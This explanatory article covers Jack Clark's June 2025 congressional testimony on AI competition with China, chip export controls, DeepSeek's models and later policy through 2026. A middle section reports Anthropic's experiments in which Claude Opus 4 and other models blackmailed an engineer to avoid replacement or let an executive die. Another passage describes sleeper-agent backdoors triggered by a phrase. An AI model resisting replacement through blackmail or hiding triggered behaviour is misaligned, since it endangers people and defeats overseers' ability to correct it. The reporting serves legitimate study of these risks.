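# Jack Clark's June 2025 testimony to Congress on AI competition with China

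## Background: Anthropic's forecast, chip controls and DeepSeek before June 2025

On 25 June 2025 Jack Clark, co-founder and then head of policy of the American AI company Anthropic, testified before a committee of the US House of Representatives on AI competition with China. He said that "powerful AI", roughly a system as able as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. He argued that the United States could and should build it before China, but that building it first would not be enough if the technology was unsafe. He asked for tighter controls on the export of advanced chips, more federal testing of AI models and faster use of AI in government.

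Anthropic had already published most of what Clark told Congress over the previous eight months, including the forecast, the case for chip controls and the request for testing. Debate in Washington over chip controls had also intensified since January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

### The witness, the committee and the company

According to his website, Clark was a journalist who covered distributed systems, quantum computers and AI research for publications such as Bloomberg BusinessWeek and The Register. He then became policy director of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later co-founded Anthropic. He also writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter with about 70,000 readers, and served on the federal government's National AI Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024. He has since become head of the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of advanced AI on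 society.

The committee, known as the Select Committee on China, studies America's economic, technological and military rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party. The House voted 365 to 65 to create it in January 2023, as The Wire China (2023) reported. Under the founding resolution of the U.S. Congress, it can investigate, hold hearings and recommend policy, but it cannot act on bills. Its members can and do introduce their own bills.

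Anthropic sells access to its AI model, Claude, to businesses of all sizes, consumers and government agencies. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark mentioned a version called Claude Gov that all 18 US intelligence agencies had deployed. He also asked for rules that would let agencies buy directly from AI companies and approve whole families of models at once. Anthropic would profit from these rules. It would also benefit from chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors at little direct cost to Anthropic, since it buys chips but doesn't sell them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips in question, has the opposite interest.

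### Where the forecast came from

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined "powerful AI" in October 2024 in an essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He had in mind a model with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, for instance.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), and with more skill than the most capable humans.
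- It carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

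Amodei's summary was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The millions of fast copies are what make it a country.

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic answered a White House call for advice on AI policy with a submission, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which listed only four properties and made them less demanding. The model now had to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. Anthropic dropped the comparison with the most capable humans at computer work and the requirements about copies and speed, but kept the phrase about a country of geniuses. Clark used the phrase in June without listing any properties. Anyone scoring the forecast therefore has to choose a definition first, because a system could meet the March list but not the October one.

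Anthropic's forecast became more definite over time. In the essay, Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but added that it could take much longer and set the question aside. By late January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he considered 2026–2027 the most likely time for AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". In its March submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a web post about the submission, it went further and wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, citing Amodei's essay, which was much more tentative. Clark's phrase to Congress, "could be buildable", was milder than the post and among the more cautious wordings of the company's forecast.

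Anthropic's date is an extrapolation, which Amodei explained in spring 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Around 2019 he and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed that models improve steadily across all kinds of cognitive tasks as developers train them with more computation and more data, a regularity known as scaling laws. They measured it on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and predicted that it would hold at $100 million and beyond. In 2019 a model could barely produce a coherent paragraph, but by 2025 people were using models to write software. Amodei argued that the same trends would lead to Nobel-level systems if they continued for "another two years, three years, maybe four years". He said the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year while spending on training was rising about tenfold, which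 together would mean about forty times more effective training each year. Anthropic also cited its newest products, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming tool Claude Code, as evidence.

Amodei put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent and said he could be wrong if a war cut off the supply of chips, a market fall dried up investment, or the newest training methods failed to work beyond mathematics and programming. His range of two to four years from spring 2025 ran to 2029, well past the date Clark gave Congress. The argument also has a gap because scaling laws relate training effort to performance on measured tasks but don't establish which score amounts to a Nobel Prize winner's ability. Anthropic did not calculate the date from the scaling curve in either the essay or the submission. The trend had held for years through enormous increases in spending, which is a good reason to take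 the forecast seriously, but the choice of late 2026 over, say, 2029 looks more like informed judgement than a calculated result.

### Why chips are the point of control

If a model's ability grows with computation, developers who lack computing power, or compute, fall behind. Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it, which is called inference. Amodei illustrated the effect of spending more on training with invented round numbers, in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

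Since 2024 the two uses have overlapped. Developers now train "reasoning" models by having them write out long chains of thought and rewarding the chains that lead to correct answers. Writing those chains is inference, so a chip that is mediocre for ordinary training but fast at producing text has become useful for building better models. Much of the later dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip is about this use.

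Compute is also easier to police than the other ingredients. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that an algorithmic secret worth $100 million may be a few lines of code. Chips are physical objects, and a leading data centre holds hundreds of thousands of them. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Senate in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that they cost $25,000 to $60,000 each. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds those machines.

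The United States began by restricting chipmaking equipment. The first Trump administration kept China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, from obtaining an extreme ultraviolet machine it had reportedly ordered in 2018, and in 2020 it stopped the Chinese company Huawei from using TSMC's factories. Allen told the Senate in December 2025 that SMIC had been stuck for years at what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation. He considers the equipment controls the most important of all.

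In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the AI chips themselves and tightened the rules on equipment, including the help that American suppliers could give to advanced Chinese factories. In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Amodei explained how the chip limit worked and why it fell short. The rule capped a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Large models are trained on thousands of chips working together, so slow links should have been a handicap. Nvidia's standard chip, the H100, exceeded the limit, so the company made a variant with slower links, the H800, and sold it to China legally. Engineers then found ways to train models despite the slower links, which Anthropic's own staff had noticed early on was possible.

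The rules of October 2023 closed that gap and banned the H800. In 2024 Nvidia introduced its next chip for China, the H20, which is weak at initial training but strong at inference. In its March submission, Anthropic asked the White House to restrict the H20. In April the Commerce Department required a licence for H20 sales to China, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that these were the first new limits on Nvidia's exports under the second Trump administration.

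In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip sales to the middle tier, partly to stop smuggling to China. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted it stricter. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### What DeepSeek R1 showed

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that the training run had cost about $6 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025, and anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek went to the top of Apple's App Store. On 27 January the Nasdaq index fell more than 3%, and Nvidia's shares lost about 17%. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. A Chinese company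 seemed to have cheaply built a model nearly as good as the best American ones, despite two years of chip controls meant to prevent that.

Within days, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that the policy had backfired. On this view, American engineers had little reason to economise because they could always add more chips, while Chinese engineers, who could not, learned to train good models with less. Once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have the efficient methods as well. Chinese companies could also get around the controls by buying chips on the black market or renting computing power located abroad.

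Amodei published his reply the same day and first disputed the price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that he judged better than V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, not billions. If that means $20 million to $50 million, DeepSeek's run cost between about a third and an eighth as much. Costs were already falling up to fourfold a year, and V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind the American models on the scaling curve, so a model of its quality should by then have cost about an eighth as much as American models of a year earlier. By this arithmetic, DeepSeek was at best on the trend. But a Chinese company had been the first to reach the expected cost, which was new and worried him.

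He noted that DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American developer had. It had probably bought its H800s before they were banned in October 2023, and the H20s were still legal. Only the H100s, about 10,000 of them by the estimate he cited to ChinaTalk, must have been smuggled or bought through a front company. So the controls had hardly begun to constrain DeepSeek. He argued that they would matter when a leading model needed millions of chips, which he expected in 2026–2027, because smuggling $100 billion of hardware, unlike $1 billion, is not feasible. If China got those chips anyway, both countries would have powerful AI. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time.

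Both arguments rely on figures that outsiders could not check. Brookings used DeepSeek's own account of its costs, while Amodei used an unconfirmed count of DeepSeek's chips and Anthropic's private figures. The arguments also conflict less than they appear to. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in July 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In another interview he said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power for the same result. This is good evidence that the controls hurt, and a shortage of chips also gives companies a reason to become efficient. But efficient methods spread, and a developer with ten times the chips can use them too. The two sides disagree over whether the number of chips would continue to matter. DeepSeek's model could not settle this, because it was trained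 largely on hardware bought before the gap in the controls closed. In December 2025, Allen concluded that the controls had both helped and hindered Chinese firms at different times.

Amodei also wanted a lead for the sake of safety, which explains how a company that worries about the dangers of AI came to favour beating China to it. He told ChinaTalk that neither country could risk slowing down if they were level, but that with a two-year lead, the United States could use six months of it to make its systems safe. He conceded that this "may be futile".

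### The testing body and the opening of the hearing

Anthropic looked to the US AI Safety Institute, a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to establish whether AI systems were safe. In August 2024 Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement with NIST that gave government specialists access to its models before release. The specialists looked for national-security risks such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. Clark told the committee that Anthropic kept full control over whether and when to release a model.

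In the March submission, Anthropic urged the new administration to preserve the institute. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that R1 had answered most questions about such weapons even when the person asking was plainly malicious. The company argued that testing should become compulsory if evidence of critical risks emerged. One reader of a reposted copy of Anthropic's summary was disappointed that it said so much about misuse and beating China and nothing about accidental harm from AI. Clark's June testimony gave accidents a prominent place. By then the administration had kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would continue the voluntary agreements and also evaluate foreign models, including Chinese ones.

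In a report of 16 April, the Select Committee accused DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party, and it demanded answers from Nvidia about its chips (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025).

The hearing began at 9:11 a.m. on 25 June, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, spoke of a new Cold War and promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to verify their location. He said DeepSeek had advanced by distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, announced a bill to bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI, and said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe. Moolenaar then introduced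 three witnesses: Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbied on AI; and Clark, who would speak last.

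## The testimony of 25 June 2025 and how it was received

Clark read his written statement to the committee almost unchanged. His argument ran as follows:

1. The United States is well placed to build powerful AI and can do it before China.
2. AI reflects the society that builds it. Democracies will produce better technology for all of humanity, while AI from authoritarian countries will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders would prefer.
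3. Winning is necessary but not sufficient, because AI is also a proliferation problem. People can misuse it to harm national security, and it can do things its makers never intended.
4. Americans can manage these dangers at home, but they can't manage them in China.

Clark based three recommendations on this. The government should maintain and strengthen controls on selling advanced chips to China, and restrict the export of some model weights. It should fund more testing at CAISI for national-security risks and less familiar ones, such as a model that resorts to blackmail. Federal agencies, especially the intelligence agencies, should adopt AI faster to keep up with new threats and learn firsthand what the technology does.

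Clark had evidence for some of these steps. Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's models for dangerous abilities, and had seen its own model attempt blackmail in an experiment. The DeepSeek tests also found a bias towards Chinese government doctrine, which gives some support to the claim about societies by showing that a government can influence a company's product. Clark's broader claims, that every system from a country must carry its politics and that democratic AI will be better for humanity, don't follow from that finding, and he simply asserted them.

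Clark also asserted that Americans can manage the dangers of AI at home but not in China. The rest of his argument depends heavily on this claim, because without it those dangers would be a reason for everyone to slow down and would give the United States no particular reason to develop AI first.

### Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek's models

Anthropic tested DeepSeek's original R1 and R1-0528, the update released in late May 2025, using some of the tests it runs on its own models. It judged that each was about six months behind the best American models when it was released. The original R1 was roughly level with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024.

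R1-0528 had improved most at hacking. Anthropic tested the models on ten difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in software inside a controlled environment. On one challenge, the success rate rose from 0% to about 40%. R1-0528 solved three of the ten every time, while the original R1 had solved none more than about 80% of the time. R1-0528 still solved the challenges about 20% less often than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, did better on six of the ten.

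The update brought smaller gains on other tests. In one, the models had to write code that speeds up the training of another language model. In another, Anthropic scored them out of 100 on tasks related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Claude models | Skilled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup in training another model | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Sonnet 3.6), 200% (Opus 4) | 400% |
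| Pathogen-related score, out of 100 | about 17 | about 22 | about 50 (Sonnet 3.7), over 80 (Sonnet 4) | not given |
| Refusals of 24 dangerous questions | not given | 4 | 13 and 12 (two Claude 4 models) | not given |

On the training task, R1-0528 achieved about a third of the speedup of a Claude model seven months older, so "six months behind" understated DeepSeek's lag there.

Experts had rated the 24 questions, which were about biological weapons, as concerning, and Anthropic expected a model to refuse at least half of them. R1-0528 fell far short of that, but the Claude models only just met it, answering 11 or 12 of the questions. The difference is real but smaller than Clark's contrast between American models with safeguards and Chinese models without them would suggest.

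To test for political bias, Anthropic had R1-0528 moderate online content, with minimal instructions about what to allow. Its decisions consistently matched known Chinese government restrictions. Both R1 models also rated content more harshly when it criticised human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States.

These results come from a competitor of DeepSeek that kept its tests private. Clark had a good reason for the secrecy, since developers can train a model to do well on a public test, and R1-0528 had looked close to the frontier on some public tests. But outsiders can't check the numbers without access to the tests. Clark proposed that the government design and run such tests.

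On the hardest questions in one evaluation of biological weaponisation, however, the R1 models beat the newest Claude models, and both companies' models beat human experts. Clark called this "an interesting exception". Yet in the same statement he wrote that a model's abilities would deserve national-security attention if it outscored the leading American models on Anthropic's tests, as R1 had on these questions.

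Clark gave a more moderate assessment on 10 September in his written answers to committee members, *Questions for the Record* (2025). He stated that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". His concern was how often they complied with harmful requests. He also wrote that R1 had "temporarily" narrowed the American lead from 18 months to six, although by his own figures R1-0528 was still only six months behind in most areas. The tests are decent evidence that DeepSeek was close behind and had weak safeguards, but they don't show that R1 was a serious danger.

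### The blackmail experiment

Clark took his example of accident risk from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude 4 models. The testers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

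Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also attempted blackmail, but less often.

The design of the test makes the 84% hard to interpret. Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers built a scenario in which its only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic judged that its concerns about Opus 4 did not amount to a major new risk, partly because the model showed no consistent harmful aims and nearly always acted openly. The experiment shows that a model can choose blackmail when it has no other way to avoid replacement, but it gives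 little evidence of how often that would happen in ordinary use.

Clark told the committee that the behaviour occurred "in some scenarios" in an extreme experiment and had not yet appeared in the real world. He did not mention the 84% figure, which would have made his account more alarming, or the lack of other options, which would have made it less alarming.

He added that models from every major AI developer behaved similarly. Two days before the hearing, Fortune covered Anthropic's new study of 16 models in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025). Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In an even more artificial scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let a company executive die. When Krishnamoorthi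 asked about this test, Clark first spoke of "edge-case scenarios", then confirmed that the AI had, in effect, killed the man to save itself.

So the Chinese model did slightly better than the American ones on the behaviour that Clark cited as a reason for Americans to build powerful AI first. If the United States can manage this risk better than China, it must be because of how its companies and government respond to such findings.

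Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on China, Clark said he shouldn't, because American companies research this behavior, publish their findings and increasingly share them with the government. If the same thing happened in a Chinese model, he said, Americans wouldn't know. But Anthropic had just tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, for this behavior, which it could do because DeepSeek lets anyone download R1. Clark's point holds better for models that Chinese developers don't release for download.

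Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said it could. Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents" had shown that a developer can train a model to seem harmless until it receives a trigger word or phrase, and then, for example, to write insecure code. He thought one of his teams would need a month to check a single model for this. "I am not sure I feel a lot better", Dunn replied, "but thank you for your answer." His doubt was reasonable, because publishing research on a fault does not fix it, and Clark had just explained how hard some faults are to find.

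### Safety against speed

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said safety and speed seemed to him like conflicting values, and asked how likely it was that getting safety right would cause the United States to lose the race. Clark compared AI to cars. He said people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, and that American manufacturers enlarged their market by competing on safety. He said the same would be true of AI, and that "so far, we do not see there being a tradeoff".

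Johnson wanted to believe this, but he also asked Thomas Mahnken, the defence strategist, whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely. Absolutely", Mahnken said. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. In his written statement, *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), he had named two ways the United States could fail: by slowing itself down out of fear, or by carelessly letting China take its innovations and data. Fox Business's report on the hearing, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, focused on this disagreement.

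Clark's answer works for some kinds of safety. A business will pay more for a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak its data. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post of 2 July. He thought Anthropic's attention to security was a commercial advantage for now, but that developers already faced some tradeoffs, such as delaying a release to check a model, and would face far more later.

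The comparison with cars is weaker for the dangers Clark had stressed. An airbag protects the person who buys the car, whereas safeguards against biological weapons mainly protect people who aren't customers, so the market gives a company less reason to pay for them. Amodei's case for a lead over China also assumed a tradeoff, since he wanted the United States to use part of that lead to work on safety. Later in the hearing, when a member asked about compulsory testing, Clark spoke of the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

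### Fifty gigawatts

When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what the country most needed to do to win, Clark chose electricity. He ranked chips second and the government's ability to set standards and test for safety third. Before the hearing, he had told Semafor that China was "building tons of nuclear plants" and was very well placed to power large data centres (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025).

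Anthropic estimated that the United States needed 50 gigawatts of net new generating capacity by 2027. In his written statement, Clark did not make clear whether this meant all new American capacity or only the part for AI. At the hearing he said he meant power for the AI industry, and later specified frontier AI.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the hearing that the United States had added just over 50 gigawatts in 2024, while China had added more than 400. If the target covered the whole country, builders could meet it in about a year at that pace, before allowing for the closure of old plants. If it covered only AI, the country would need a full year's worth of construction on top of what everyone else needed. Much of the new capacity is also solar, which doesn't provide the round-the-clock power that data centres need. Clark didn't show how Anthropic had arrived at the figure,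 and when Torres pressed him on tax credits for clean energy, he declined to discuss particular sources of power.

### Mark Beall's two races

Clark, Mahnken and most of the members spoke of a single race. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, said there were two. One is for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical advantage over China, and he wanted the United States to win it. The other leads to artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He described this race as "humanity against time" and concluded in his written statement that it "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). He said people might lose control of such a system if any country built it under present conditions.

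He recommended much the same as Clark for the commercial race, including tighter control of chips and faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He asked Congress to respond to the other race by setting up a classified programme to measure how likely AI systems are to escape control or serve as weapons. He also wanted the government to be open to narrow talks with Beijing on superintelligence, and wrote that the two countries might need a treaty if they could find a way to verify it. He was more cautious when he spoke, leaving out the treaty and saying that the United States should consider talks if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent.

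Beall and Clark disagree over what an American victory would achieve. Clark argues that it would give the technology to people who can manage it. Beall argues that it matters less who builds superintelligence first, because nobody can yet manage it. The blackmail results fit Beall's view at least as well as Clark's, because American models behaved no better than the Chinese one.

But Beall's two races are hard to separate. The same companies run both, with the same chips and models, and the "deregulation and acceleration" he wanted in the first would probably speed up the second. When Moran asked for a red line, Beall suggested the point at which an AI system can do AI research and build its own successors. Governments could at least test for that, though he didn't explain how either country could verify that the other had stopped there.

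Other members and witnesses disagreed about negotiation. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement modelled on the Geneva Conventions. Mahnken thought the world was "so far from that" because nobody knew how AI would develop, and preferred that the United States lead its allies towards a democratic approach. He also worried that Chinese commanders might trust AI too much and start a war they couldn't win. In his September answers to Moulton, Clark recommended keeping humans involved in high-risk decisions and argued that export controls would preserve American bargaining power, but he didn't propose talks with Beijing.

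### The first responses

Commentators who worry about advanced AI were mostly struck by how seriously the members took it. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst and forecaster, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", in commentary quoted by Mowshowitz. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Shakeel Hashim found a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Members' remarks support both assessments. Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research, and Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country could lose control of a superintelligence.

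Tokuda, however, had run out of time and had to ask for the answer in writing. Hashim and Mowshowitz both noted that most of the hearing was about beating China. Hashim also pointed out that Congress seemed ready that same week to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The hearing showed that several members of both parties had begun to ask informed questions, but it did not show that Congress was ready to act on them.

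Mowshowitz was harder on Clark. He thought Clark had said many helpful things well, but had "constantly pulled back from the brink", stressing smaller concerns and passing up chances to explain how serious the situation was. He wrote that Anthropic "knows it is worse than you know" and hides this because it thinks that is good strategy. He agreed with Clark's advice to publish research and study Chinese models, but said this advice didn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry.

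The criticism of Clark's answer on jobs is fair. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked what to do about unemployment among young graduates, and Clark recommended collecting more data from AI companies. When Khanna asked for other ideas, Clark said they had to start with data. He didn't mention that Amodei, his chief executive, had predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Beall, answering the same question, warned of people who were "not just unemployed" but "unemployable".

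The charge of hiding things is harder to support. Mowshowitz didn't identify any finding that Anthropic had withheld, and Anthropic had itself published the research on blackmail and sleeper agents that alarmed the members. Clark's reassurance to Dunn also matched the company's published view that Opus 4 posed no major new risk. He did, however, play down the danger from the much stronger systems he expected within two years.

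Clark's restraint can be defended. He was speaking to a committee that exists to compete with China, at a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and he wanted its support for chip controls and more testing. Some members were wary of Anthropic. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, brought up its staff's past roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark replied that its goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". He might have lost the committee's support if he had dwelt on human extinction. Mowshowitz acknowledged this difficulty but thought Clark had made the wrong choice. Clark's restraint meant that the plainest warnings came from a lobbyist, while Clark, the only witness who built these systems, told a worried congressman that he didn't need to worry.

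## Chip exports and the race with China, July 2025 to December 2026

Clark's first request to Congress was for tighter chip controls, because the competition with China "fundamentally runs on compute". According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on China, he said that every leading AI company had underestimated its computing needs for two and a half years, which suggests that Nvidia had plenty of customers outside China. He also told Moolenaar that stopping shipments to China was only part of the task, and that companies renting out computing power in other countries needed safeguards to avoid "accidentally selling compute to our rivals".

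The administration first loosened its controls on chip exports to China. It had halted H20 sales in April 2025, but three months later it assured Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Clark objected to H20 sales to China in his September answers to the committee, mainly because of the chip's memory. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, so its speed often depends more on how fast the memory delivers data than on how fast the chip calculates. The United States restricted exports of the best high-bandwidth memory, but the H20 came with it built in. Clark cited an estimate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the H20 ran models about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C and 20% faster than the H100, which Nvidia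 could not sell to China.

Chinese companies wanted the H20. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion worth in the first quarter of 2025, although some of that may have been stockpiling ahead of a ban. DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which is better evidence that Chinese hardware was not yet an adequate substitute. But Clark overreached when he wrote that H20s would let Chinese developers train and deploy leading models "in weeks rather than years". He cited nothing that supports this, and by his own figures DeepSeek was only six months behind.

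He also wanted better enforcement and supported a $303 million budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. He pointed to a $390 million fraud case in Singapore, which he described as a scheme to transfer servers to DeepSeek. At the hearing, Beall had cited an estimate by two think tanks that smugglers took about 100,000 advanced chips, worth $2 billion, into China in 2024.

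### The H200 decision

Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Meanwhile, by the end of the year the administration had opened the market further by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made this a rule in January 2026. Officials would now decide licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

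For months, few chips arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler does not seem to have held up sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he had pressed his staff to approve them faster.

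China also controlled the trade. In August it approved deliveries of H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent under import licences granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third financial quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the prices Allen gave the Senate, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 40,000 to 96,000 chips. By comparison, DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 in January 2025. Legal sales in that one quarter were worth more than the estimated value of chips smuggled in all of 2024.

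On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China and did not include them in its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt was Nvidia's decision, and the company still had Washington's approval to sell.

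### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips can rent them in other countries. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that its licence rules apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the law firm CM Trade Law. A subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, needed a licence to buy advanced chips. It could still rent them from a Malaysian data centre, because the rules covered sales, not remote access.

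In mid-November, the administration moved to close this gap with a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips. Sellers also need new licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

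This is close to what Clark had asked for 17 months earlier, but a scandal may have helped to bring it about. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had resigned as chief executive the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The executive reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If that figure is right, Megaspeed's purchases were several times larger than all the smuggling estimated for 2024, though nobody has established how many of its chips went to China.

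The bureau stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Agencies rarely credit their own rules to others, and China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported an economist's view that officials in Beijing attributed the new restrictions to divisions within the administration. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled that month. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve the dispute over chips.

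### The case for selling

Huang had argued against the controls for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country". The strategic argument for selling is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for those chips and so keep buying them, which gives the United States influence over Chinese AI. Under a ban, the argument goes, the United States would lose that influence and developers would turn to Huawei, which could spend the extra revenue on better chips and eventually compete with Nvidia around the world.

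Nvidia has less money at stake for now than the argument might suggest. In one quarter it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2% of the $107.6 billion it reported in data-centre revenue. It might have sold far more without restrictions from either government.

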